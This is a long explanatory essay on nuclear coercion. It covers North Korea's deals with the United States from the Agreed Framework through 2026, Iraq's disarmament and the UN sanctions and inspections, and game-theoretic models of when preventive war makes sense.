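The two unfinished reactors mattered more. The smaller one, rated at 50 megawatts, could have made about 55 kilograms of plutonium a year. If North Korea had started it in 1997, it would have had enough for more than 40 additional bombs by 2002, though the famine might well have delayed the start. Both sites decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never finished either reactor. The agreement therefore prevented North Korea from making at least eight bombs' worth of plutonium, and plausibly about fifty.

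### The dispute over uranium

In October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, became the first senior official of George W. Bush's administration to negotiate in Pyongyang. According to the Center for American Progress, Kelly accused North Korea of having a secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. The Americans said afterward that North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied.

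The Agreed Framework had frozen only the plutonium plants, but it also committed North Korea to take steps toward carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. A secret enrichment program therefore violated the spirit of the agreement and probably its letter. North Korea had complaints of its own, chiefly that the reactors were years behind schedule.

The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments that autumn. In December North Korea removed the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then restarted the reactor and reprocessed the 8,000 fuel rods. In an article reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, Jonathan Pollack of the Naval War College writes that the two governments undid nearly a decade of diplomacy "with stunning rapidity," while American officials were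 preoccupied with Iraq.

In January 2004 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the plutonium they had produced. According to Foreign Policy's *When the Same North Korea Policy Fails Over and Over Again* (2023), a senior scientist asked, "Would you like to see our product?" Hecker then held a sealed glass jar of it to check whether it was warm, as plutonium should be.

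When Kelly arrived in October 2002, North Korea was much closer to a plutonium bomb than to a uranium one. According to the Berggruen Institute's *We are teetering on the edge of a hinge point*, it had no nuclear weapons and less than a few kilograms of plutonium. It probably had no highly enriched uranium, and its program to enrich uranium in spinning machines called centrifuges was just beginning. It would need years to produce enriched uranium, but its fuel rods were ready to reprocess and could yield plutonium within months. By ending the oil shipments over the uranium program, the United States lost the freeze on plutonium.

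Some officials wanted the Agreed Framework to end. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later described the intelligence on North Korea's uranium enrichment as the hammer he had been looking for to shatter it.

### Later deals

China hosted the next round of diplomacy, the Six-Party Talks, which also included the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In a Joint Statement on September 19, 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and programs. The United States said it had no intention of attacking the North, and the other parties offered energy aid. They put off discussing a light-water reactor until "an appropriate time."

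Four days earlier, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its business with North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. The damage went far beyond that sum, because banks elsewhere began refusing North Korean customers for fear of losing access to the American financial system. North Korea would not return to the talks until it had its money back.

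The Treasury had legal grounds for acting, and its investigation had begun well before the statement. But to Pyongyang, it looked as if one part of the American government had promised better relations while another attacked North Korea's finances. Pauly's point about multiple coercers applies even though both were part of the same government.

North Korea tested long-range and shorter-range missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear device on October 9. The explosion was weak, less than a kiloton, but within four months the United States had agreed to a new deal and to help return the money. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007 and began to disable it. By the end of 2008 the United States had shipped the 200,000 tons of fuel oil it had promised and taken North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

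The talks then stalled over how to verify what the North had declared. After the UN Security Council condemned a long-range rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea left the talks, expelled the inspectors again and carried out a second nuclear test in May. The disabling work had some lasting effect, since the reactor did not run again until 2013.

The Obama administration tried a smaller exchange. On February 29, 2012, North Korea announced that it would suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests and let monitors back into key parts of its program, and the United States announced 240,000 tons of food aid. Manyin and Nikitin describe how this "Leap Day" deal failed. On March 16, North Korea said it would launch a satellite, which requires much the same technology as a long-range missile. American negotiators had reportedly warned during the talks that they would treat a launch as a violation.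 But the two governments had announced the deal in separate statements, without a shared text that settled whether a satellite launch would violate it. North Korea launched on April 13, and the United States suspended the food aid. North Korea conducted its third nuclear test in February 2013.

### How much nuclear capacity gives the most leverage?

Pauly counts the 1994 freeze as a success for American coercion. The political scientist Tristan Volpe sees it as a case of a weak state using the threat of a bomb to get something from a strong one. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) asks when a country with nuclear latency but no bomb has the most bargaining power.

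A country that seeks concessions by threatening to build a bomb has to convince the United States that it will build one if refused and won't if it gets the concessions. The threat is empty if the country has no way of making plutonium or enriched uranium. As its program advances, the threat becomes more serious, but the promise of restraint becomes harder to believe. A country that is months from a bomb can cheat quickly, and the effort it has already made suggests that it wants the weapon more than the concessions. To prove otherwise, it has to make a real sacrifice, such as giving up material or admitting inspectors. This is the assurance dilemma again, except that the weak state is making the threats.

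Suppose the United States would make concessions worth up to 100 units to be certain that a country will not build a bomb. A deal justifies concessions only to the extent that it makes a bomb less likely.

| Stage of the program | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance with a deal | Most the United States would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Able to make bomb material | 70% | 20% | 50 |
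| On the verge of a bomb | 95% | 70% | 25 |

The percentages are invented, but they show why leverage can fall as capacity rises. Volpe calls the middle range a "sweet spot" and finds that it begins and ends around the ability to produce bomb material. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) tests the idea on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

North Korea in 1994 fits the theory well, and Volpe also counts it as support. Its threat was serious because it had a working reactor, a reprocessing plant and fuel containing plutonium. Its promise had some value because it probably did not have a bomb and inspectors could watch the plants and fuel rods every day. In return, it got the prospect of two modern reactors, years of oil and a path to normal relations.

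The years after 2002 are a harder test of the theory, and the results are mixed. American energy aid nearly stopped between 2003 and North Korea's first nuclear test, a period when the country had separated plutonium and was suspected of enriching uranium. The theory predicts this for a country that has moved past the sweet spot, but one would also expect it from an administration that disliked making concessions to North Korea.

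The payments resumed after North Korea tested a bomb. Manyin and Nikitin's figures for fuel oil and disablement work total $191 million for 2007 through 2009, or about $64 million a year. That is more than the annual average under the Agreed Framework, though inflation may account for some of the difference. The 2007 deal was smaller only in that it included no reactors and did not last.

One way to reconcile this with the theory is that after 2006 North Korea could no longer credibly promise to stay without a bomb, but it could still promise to shut down a particular reactor, and inspectors could check that it had. The size of the concessions a state can win may depend more on how easily its promise can be verified than on how close it is to a weapon. A promise to stop enriching uranium everywhere in the country is much harder to check than a promise to shut one reactor, because centrifuges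 fit into ordinary-looking buildings and give off little that a satellite can detect.

### Blackmail, or a bargain that Washington abandoned?

Many American officials concluded that North Korea created crises to collect aid for ending them, then continued its nuclear program. A good deal of evidence supports this. The North was acquiring enrichment technology while it received American oil. In 1999, the peak year for food aid, it let American inspectors into a suspicious underground site at Kumchang-ri, which turned out to be an empty tunnel. The United States paid for a shutdown at Yongbyon in the 1990s and again in 2007, and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates said in 2009 that he was tired of buying the same horse twice. The fuel rods also stayed in the country, so North Korea could start making bombs almost at once when the first deal ended.

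Hecker, who visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010, rejects this account. In *Hinge Points*, he and Serbin argue that the North followed a "dual-track strategy." At the end of the Cold War, Kim Il Sung decided that a long-term relationship with the United States was his government's best chance of survival, because he could no longer rely on Russia or China. He wanted to negotiate from strength, and his only strength was the nuclear program. He and his successors therefore pursued diplomacy and the bomb together. They put more effort into one when the other was going badly, while American governments kept demanding that they choose between the two.

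Hecker's "hinge points" are moments when an American decision made matters worse because nobody had weighed its technical consequences. The Arms Control Association's *Hinge Points*, a review of the book, counts at least six, beginning with October 2002. Hecker blames Bolton in particular, writing that "Bolton's hammer" had given the world "the North's bombs" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft, 2023).

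Hecker's evidence is limited because he went as a guest, and he acknowledges that his hosts wanted him to report that they had a credible deterrent. He thinks North Korea sometimes sped up its nuclear work before diplomacy had had a fair chance, and that it negotiated mostly to buy time after the Agreed Framework collapsed. He also says that none of the three Kims would have given up the weapons option before getting the relationship they wanted with the United States. A skeptic could accept all of this and still question whether that position differs from never giving up the option.

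Both sides agree that North Korea always kept a way to the bomb open. They disagree about whether limits that left it a way were worth the concessions. The plutonium figures support Hecker's position. If North Korea's only aim in 1994 was to gain time for a bomb, stopping its fastest route for eight years and letting two large reactors fall into ruin was a strange choice. Whatever Kim Jong Il's intentions were, the United States gained more from those years than North Korea did.

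The 2002 decision to stop the oil shipments also looks bad whether or not North Korea was sincere. If it was, the United States abandoned a working agreement, and if it was cheating, the inspectors and the freeze were even more valuable, because the North would use the plutonium as soon as it could. The best argument for the decision is that continuing to reward a cheat would have taught North Korea and others that cheating is safe. That is a real drawback, but the administration could have withheld the reactors, which the North wanted more and which were far from finished, and kept supplying oil for as long as the plutonium stayed under seal.

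The skeptics have the stronger argument about the final goal. No concession, under any president, led North Korea to dismantle its program, and nothing in Hecker's account shows that it would have done so if the Agreed Framework had survived. The concessions did limit the program for as long as the payments and inspections lasted.

### North Korea's arsenal and diplomacy in 2026

North Korea revealed a modern centrifuge plant to Hecker's team in 2010. In September 2017 it tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons, about fifteen times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That November it launched a missile that could reach all of the United States. Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in 2011, then met President Trump three times, in Singapore, Hanoi and at the inter-Korean border. In Hanoi, in February 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon in return for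 relief from the main UN sanctions. Trump refused, partly because North Korea also had enrichment plants elsewhere.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier (Metro Seoul, *North Korean warheads up 10 in a year to an estimated 60*, 2026). Other figures vary widely. In August, Trump said North Korea had 57. South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, responded with a figure of 80 to 120, then said he had taken it from a private research institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026).

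The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and works mainly from satellite images. In September 2026 it reported a new building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). The agency also found that an expanded annex at Kangson, another enrichment site, had started operating.

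Trump spent much of the year trying to arrange a fourth meeting with Kim Jong Un. In August he ordered the military to scale back joint exercises with South Korea, but Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, gave a guarded reply, according to *Seoul watches Trump-Kim summit push as Pyongyang gives guarded response* (Yi, 2026). Trump traveled to China for a summit in November and came home without seeing Kim. *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026) reports that the official American position is no concessions without full denuclearization.

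In private, the administration may have been more flexible. The Korea Times' *Was Seoul in the dark over Trump-Kim summit bid?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials considered declaring the Korean War over and softening the demand for denuclearization if the North limited its nuclear and missile tests. South Korea objects to any such bargain. One of its officials said that talks would be unacceptable if they accepted the North's existing weapons and only froze further production.

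North Korea wants the United States to recognize it as a nuclear-armed state and to end what it calls a hostile policy. In June it described the question of denuclearization as "irreversibly finalized" (The Korea Times, *N. Korea calls denuclearization an 'irreversibly finalized' matter*, 2026). Kim made a state visit to China in the first week of December. On December 4, South Korea's ambassador to Washington, Kang Kyung-wha, said talks between Trump and Kim were still possible, but North Korea had not accepted any of Trump's invitations (Park, *Kim-Trump talks remain possible, top envoy to US says*, 2026).

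## Why could Iraq not convince the United States that it had disarmed?

North Korea kept open a way to build a bomb through every deal it made, but Iraq gave up its weapons in the early 1990s. It destroyed some in front of UN inspectors and others in secret, yet the United States invaded in 2003, believing Iraq still had them. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the chapter on Iraq in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, uses captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to show how he and his advisers saw the demand to disarm over the years.

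### The bargain of 1991

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on April 3, set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would deal with the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the IAEA with the nuclear one. UNSCOM could also choose to inspect sites that Iraq had not declared. The resolution allowed 45 days to plan this work and another 45 to carry it out.

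In return, Iraq could hope for an end to the economic sanctions that the Council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a fund to compensate Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The United States could use its veto to block that agreement and keep the ban in place. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the separate ban on selling goods to Iraq in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices," a phrase that could cover almost anything the government did.

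The promise was therefore weaker than it looked, and American officials weakened it further. Shortly after the war, Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, said that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam was in power.

### What the inspectors found

Inspectors checked Iraq's declarations against site visits, seized documents, interviews with scientists, and records from foreign equipment suppliers. A former inspector, writing in the newspaper Dawn, describes a seven-year cycle in which inspectors proved a declaration false, Iraq amended it to fit the new evidence, and the amended version also turned out to be false. American officials called this "cheat and retreat." When inspectors found calutrons, large machines that use magnets to enrich uranium, Iraq said they were for civilian research.

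In September 1991, Iraqi guards held a team of inspectors in a parking lot for four days to stop them from leaving with documents they had found on Iraq's nuclear weapons work. When inspectors later asked for a better explanation of Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on bomb design, Saddam let them demolish the site instead of providing one.

Despite Iraq's obstruction, UNSCOM by its own count supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tons of chemical agents and 48 long-range missiles. The IAEA had removed the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium by early 1994.

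### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

According to Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge program, Saddam ordered work to resume immediately after the Gulf War. Resolution 687 changed his mind, because a breach would end the ceasefire and could restart the war. He then had his people destroy Iraq's undeclared weapons and most of the records that could have proved they were gone.

Pauly traces this decision to Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, who argued that Iraq should declare only what the UN already knew. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz feared that any further admission would give the United States a pretext to attack. They also expected the inspections to be short, which was reasonable given the resolution's timetable. By August 1991, Saddam was complaining to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread"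 in return.

The secrecy made it hard for Iraq to account for its weapons. Inspectors estimated how many remained by taking the number Iraq had made or imported and subtracting those it had used or destroyed. If any of these figures was uncertain, so was the estimate. For example, an Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s, but Iraq had declared using 19,500. Hans Blix, who led the later inspections, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tons of chemical agent. Either poor wartime records or a hidden stockpile could explain the gap.

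Even after occupying Iraq, the United States could not account for every weapon Iraq had declared. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned its captured leaders, and in 2004 it published its key findings, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent*. Iraq had declared 157 bombs filled with biological agents. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of them but could not say what had happened to the other 25.

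Fear of punishment explains much of the concealment, but the inspectors were also right to suspect that Iraq was hiding a biological weapons program. Between 1992 and 1994 Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant that it passed off as a maker of animal feed and pesticide. The Survey Group judged that Iraq meant to preserve its biological program and gave it up only in late 1995, when the economy was at its lowest point. That judgment fits poorly with Pauly's view that by 1993 Saddam had stopped trying to keep his options open.

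After his capture, Saddam gave the FBI another explanation, that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran unsure of what he had, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The Survey Group also found that fear of Iran was his main reason for wanting such weapons. But Pauly finds no new evidence for a deliberate bluff, and Iraq's formal position throughout was that it had no weapons left. The tapes are better evidence than a prisoner's account of his own motives, and they show a government worried mostly about the United States and the UN.

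### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq faced what the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls the "cheater's dilemma," in which further admissions made it less likely that sanctions would end, but continued denial also kept them in place.

The dilemma became acute in August 1995. That May, Kamil was still advising Saddam to keep quiet about how far the biological program had gone. In July Iraq admitted the program had existed but denied putting the agents into weapons. On August 7 Kamil fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads, a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb in 1990, and a network for buying equipment in Europe. He also said that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

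Iraqi officials did not know how much Kamil would reveal, so they prepared to reveal everything themselves. They packed documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA concluded years later that Iraq had really been trying to disclose its programs while blaming Kamil for hiding them. But at the time, the inspectors learned of weapons they had not suspected, and Western analysts decided that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

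A hypothetical example shows why that conclusion did so much damage. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that any one search would find them 60 percent of the time. After five searches find nothing, the analyst should put the chance of hidden weapons at about 1 percent. The analyst then learns that Iraq has fooled inspectors for years, and decides that each search had only a 10 percent chance of finding hidden weapons. The same five searches now leave a 37 percent chance that the weapons exist. By admitting how well it had cheated, Iraq made the other evidence that it had disarmed less convincing.

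Braut-Hegghammer also stresses that Saddam had trouble controlling his officials. They were afraid to disclose anything that might anger him, even when he had authorized the disclosure. Some had secrets of their own. The Survey Group found two cases in which enrichment scientists had kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative. Pauly accepts this account but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because after 1995 the Americans could not recognize Iraqi openness. Vice President Dick Cheney later cited the Kamil affair as evidence that defectors revealed more than inspectors did.

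### Sanctions with or without inspectors

At first, Saddam had some reason to think that compliance would bring relief from sanctions. In November 1993 Iraq accepted permanent monitoring of its factories, hoping that the Security Council would lift sanctions at once. France and Russia were willing to ease them in stages, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. When the next UNSCOM report brought no relief, Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait in October 1994 to force a decision, then backed down after the United States sent reinforcements.

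Saddam's advisers grew steadily more pessimistic. Early in 1995 Aziz predicted that the United States would find political objections once the technical ones were gone. After Kamil's defection, UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had hidden its programs, and asked to enter military bases and Saddam's palaces. The Iraqis took this as proof that the inspectors' real target was the government. They were partly right, since American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for spying. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

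American policy supported that reading. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, delivered on March 26, 1997, Albright (1997) rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. She said Iraq had to comply with every Council resolution, including those on Kuwaiti prisoners, stolen property and the treatment of its own people. She added that the evidence was "overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions will never be peaceful," and offered talks to a "successor regime." Albright could point to paragraph 21 for these wider conditions, but paragraph 22 tied the ban on oil exports only to disarmament and compensation.

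In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated access to the palaces. The Clinton administration again made clear that it would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept the new agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*. On October 31 Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support Saddam's removal and committed the government to helping Iraqi opposition groups.

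Domestic politics made a softer policy difficult. Lee Feinstein, a State Department official at the time, recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked any large reduction in sanctions. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said afterward that his strategy could work only if the sanctions would end once Iraq had disarmed, and that no American government could take the political risk of ending them.

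Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors on August 5, 1998, before the Iraq Liberation Act became law, so the act cannot have caused the break, though earlier statements may have. In a meeting that year, Saddam assured his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw." He expected bombing and told them to prepare for the worst. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on December 16, and the United States and Britain struck Iraq with aircraft and missiles for four days in Operation Desert Fox. If the strikes were meant to make Iraq cooperate, they failed, because Iraq let no UN weapons inspectors back in for almost four years.

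The Iraqi case is Pauly's strongest evidence for the importance of assurance. Saddam believed the threat but still refused, because he did not think complying would spare him punishment. The case is weaker evidence against Haun's view that targets resist demands that endanger their rule, because by 1998 the United States was openly calling for a change of government in Iraq.

### How many people did the sanctions kill?

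Before 1990, Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food and paid for it with oil. The sanctions took away most of that income, and the 1991 bombing damaged the country's power, water and sewage systems. The government rationed food from the start of the sanctions. In 1995 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil to buy food and medicine. Saddam did not accept this Oil-for-Food program until his economy was close to collapse, and it began only in late 1996.

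Living conditions were undoubtedly terrible, but the number of children who died as a result is much less certain, because the estimates come from surveys in which mothers reported births and deaths.

| Survey | Who asked the questions | Deaths under age five per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | Mostly Jordanian students | 43 in 1985–90, then 128 in the first eight months of 1991 |
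| UN food agency, Baghdad, 1995 | Iraqi government staff | 41 before sanctions, 198 after |
| Repeat survey, Baghdad, 1996 | Iraqi staff with foreign supervisors | 38 after |
| Unicef, center and south, 1999 | Iraqi government staff | 56 in 1984–89, 131 in 1994–99 |
| Three national surveys, 2004, 2006 and 2011 | Teams working after Saddam's fall | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

The 1995 survey led to an estimate that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. In a 1996 television interview, a reporter asked Albright whether the sanctions were worth the deaths of half a million children, and she answered that "the price is worth it." She later regretted not challenging the figure.

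By then, the figure was already in doubt. *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions* (Spagat 2010) describes how Sarah Zaidi, the lead researcher, returned to Baghdad in 1996 with foreign supervisors and could not confirm most of the deaths that families had supposedly reported a year earlier. She partly retracted the estimate.

The 1999 Unicef survey again seemed to show nearly half a million extra child deaths over eight years. It reported a rise of 75 deaths per 1,000 births, which means 60,000 extra deaths a year in a country with perhaps 800,000 annual births. But the three surveys after 2003 found no such rise. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) concludes that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when staff entered the results. Data from the Kurdish north support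 this conclusion. Sanctions applied there too, but Saddam's officials did not run the survey, and the reported death rate fell back sharply after 1991.

Some still reject this finding, including the campaign group GICJ in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. The later surveys have flaws. The organizers of the 2004 survey sent interviewers back to every household because they thought mothers were leaving out many deaths, and a UN inquiry largely dismissed the results. But three separate surveys later agreed with one another, and the UN lowered its estimates in 2009.

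This does not mean the sanctions were harmless. Child mortality fell steadily in neighboring countries but stayed at about 40 per 1,000 in Iraq. In an exchange with Emersberger, a critic, Spagat himself thought it likely that sanctions and the wars had slowed Iraq's progress. If the rate would otherwise have been 30, about 8,000 extra children died each year. War damage and Saddam's policies would account for some of those deaths, and no survey can separate the causes.

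### The inspectors return

Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final chance to comply in November 2002, and inspectors returned that month while a large American force gathered nearby. Iraq submitted a new declaration in December, but the UN judged it incomplete and mostly a repetition of old material. Iraq would have had little new to declare if it had no weapons, but it might have submitted much the same document if it was hiding them.

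Blix recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and produce witnesses. When the inspectors found that the Al Samud II missile could fly about 30 kilometers farther than the rules allowed, Iraq began destroying its stock of them. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain this late cooperation, since the United States had done nothing to reassure Saddam. The cooperation fits the argument for stronger threats better, although Iraq by then had no weapons programs to give up.

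US officials were so used to suspecting Iraq that they treated even this cooperation as evidence against it. In a speech at the UN in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell cited an intercepted conversation as proof of concealment. In it, one Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later Pentagon study of captured records found that the order was an attempt to comply, which Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread. The inspectors left in March, days before the invasion.

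### What Iraq had in 2003

The Survey Group found no stockpiles and no active program to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

| Program | What the Survey Group found | Capacity to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it | Declined every year after 1991 |
| Chemical | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991; a few old, abandoned munitions left | Mustard gas in three to six months; nerve agents within two years, with imported ingredients |
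| Biological | Weapons destroyed in 1991–92; some bacterial samples kept; no sign of a military program after 1996 | A basic program within weeks or months |
| Missiles | No Scuds; some missiles slightly over the permitted range | Designs for ranges of up to 1,000 kilometers, none in production |

### Would Iraq have rebuilt?

The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to recreate his weapons programs once sanctions ended. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and had helped deter American forces from marching on Baghdad in 1991. His government kept its nuclear scientists from leaving their jobs and raised their pay. But Saddam had no written plan, and the conclusion about his intentions rests largely on what detainees inferred from his remarks. The Independent reported that his former science adviser expected him to restart every program but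 had never heard him say so explicitly.

Saddam's intentions matter because they support the best defense of American policy. Albright argued in 1997 that an Iraq free of sanctions and inspections would pick up where it had left off, with more than 7,500 nuclear scientists and technicians still in the country. The record also suggests that Iraq would not have disarmed without pressure. Saddam restarted his centrifuge program after the war and stopped only under threat. The Survey Group thought that he later refrained from making chemical weapons because he wanted sanctions to end or feared an attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* lists seven Iraqi agencies involved in the deception, from the president's office to military intelligence, which is hard to explain as confusion among frightened officials.

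Pressure was probably necessary in 1991, and may have been until 1995. But keeping sanctions until Saddam fell depended on other countries enforcing them, and those countries were losing interest. Iraq earned about $11 billion outside the UN's controls between the early 1990s and 2003, mostly through trade deals with other governments. The Survey Group judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice, without having convinced anyone that it had disarmed.

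Under Resolution 687, the Council could instead have ended the ban on Iraqi oil while keeping the arms embargo and the permanent monitoring that Iraq had accepted in 1993. Iraq would then have had something to gain from finishing its disclosures, and inspectors could have watched for any attempt to rebuild. But Saddam might have expelled them once the oil money was flowing again, and the United States would then have had to enforce monitoring by threatening air strikes. By the end of 1998 it was carrying out air strikes anyway, and there were no inspectors left in Iraq.

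## When does preventive war make sense, and what did the 2003 invasion show?

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its officials feared what Iraq might be able to do in a few years, though they did not expect an attack that spring. They thought a war would be easier to win before Iraq grew more dangerous. This kind of reasoning can be sound, but it depends on guesses about the future, and most of the guesses made in 2003 were wrong.

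### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

A state about to become stronger could promise its enemy not to exploit its new strength. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out when that promise is too weak to prevent war.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy 20 of this, and the winner would take the other 80. The weaker state has a 10 percent chance of winning, so war is worth an average of 72 a year to the stronger state and 8 to the weaker one. Now suppose a weapons program will soon raise the weaker state's chance to 50 percent. It could then expect 40 a year from fighting, so it would accept no less in a settlement, and the stronger state could keep at most 60. The stronger state does better by fighting now, because it can expect 72 a year.

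Both states would prefer a permanent split of 80 and 20 to this war. But once the weaker state can demand 40, it has no reason to settle for 20, and no higher authority can force it to. A large concession in advance wouldn't solve the problem either. If the weaker state handed over all 100 this year, the stronger state would gain 28 compared with fighting, but it would lose 12 every year afterward, so the gain would offset little more than two years of losses.

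If the program raised the weaker state's chance of winning to only 30 percent, it could insist on 24. The stronger state would keep 76 and have no reason to fight. In general, a patient state prefers war now if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in its enemy's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the rise has to exceed 25 percentage points. The weaker state's present chance of winning does not appear in the formula, so the danger comes from a large and rapid change in the balance of power rather than from a large imbalance itself, and few things change the balance as fast as a first nuclear weapon.

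Powell finds that the same condition can lead to war when states bargain over a source of military power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. Weapons programs are also a source of military power, so a superpower may be unable to trust a weak state that arms, while a weak state that disarms is unable to trust the superpower.

The model assumes that both states know how far the balance of power will shift. In practice they have to estimate the shift from past and present strength, and *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that do this. Commitment problems still cause wars between these states, but less often than the standard theory predicts.

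### Attacking a program that may not exist

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build weapons, which the other side can try to deter. If everyone could see a weapons program begin, the threat of war would be enough to stop it without a war. But a state may try to build a weapon in secret and reveal it when it is too late to attack. Its enemy knows this, and may attack on suspicion alone.

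Suppose war would do the stronger state 10 units of harm, and living with an armed adversary would do it 30. If there is a 50 percent chance that the suspected weapons program exists, holding back does 15 units of harm on average, so the stronger state attacks. War is the less harmful choice on average whenever that chance is above one in three.

Now suppose the stronger state sends inspectors first, and they would find a real program 60 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, 50 countries would have a program and 50 would not. The inspectors would miss 20 of the 50 programs and find nothing in the other 50 countries. After a clean inspection, the chance of a program is therefore 20 in 70, or about 29 percent. That is below one in three, so the stronger state should hold back, even though the inspectors might well have missed a program.

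Inspecting first leads to an average loss of 9, compared with 10 for attacking at once. The difference is small, and a long delay could erase it. But the example is too favorable to war, because it assumes that war always succeeds and causes no losses beyond the 10.

| Assumption | War pays if the chance of a program is above |
|---|---|
| War costs 10 and always succeeds | 33% |
| War costs 10 but leaves the program intact three times in ten | 48% |
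| War costs 20 and always succeeds | 67% |
| War costs 30 or more | Never |

If war does the stronger state little harm and reliably works, that state will attack on weak evidence. Its enemies will also be less likely to risk a secret program, so more of the states it attacks will turn out not to have one.

### Why the United States kept facing this choice

Monteiro's theory of unipolarity explains why these disputes became common after the Cold War, when weak states no longer had a rival superpower to protect them. "We don't have a patron anymore," Tariq Aziz complained after the Gulf War.

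Most weak states deal with this by going along with the United States. A few do not, often because the United States is allied with neighbors they have fought. Even if it leaves them alone for now, they can't be sure it always will. Monteiro argues that such states have a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, the most reliable deterrent they can build without an ally.

The United States has strong reasons to stop hostile states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Once such a state has a usable arsenal, the United States can no longer safely threaten to overthrow its government, and its neighbors may want nuclear weapons too. Washington therefore demands that it end its weapons program. Giving in would certainly leave the weaker state vulnerable, so it has a reason to refuse. Refusal makes a preventive war likely but not certain, and the weaker state would probably lose it. Such a war also gives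 other governments in the same position a reason to build weapons faster. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told American diplomats that their country had nuclear weapons.

The United States entered four wars in the first 22 years after the Cold War, a rate of 18 per century, compared with about 3 or 4 per century for each great power in earlier periods. Wohlforth (2012), reviewing Monteiro's work in *Article Review 17*, calls these figures a "very convoluted way" of pointing to Iraq and Afghanistan. He considers the period the most peaceful on record by most other measures, including the number of people killed. Both claims can be true, because the war rate covers only the United States while Wohlforth is describing the whole world.

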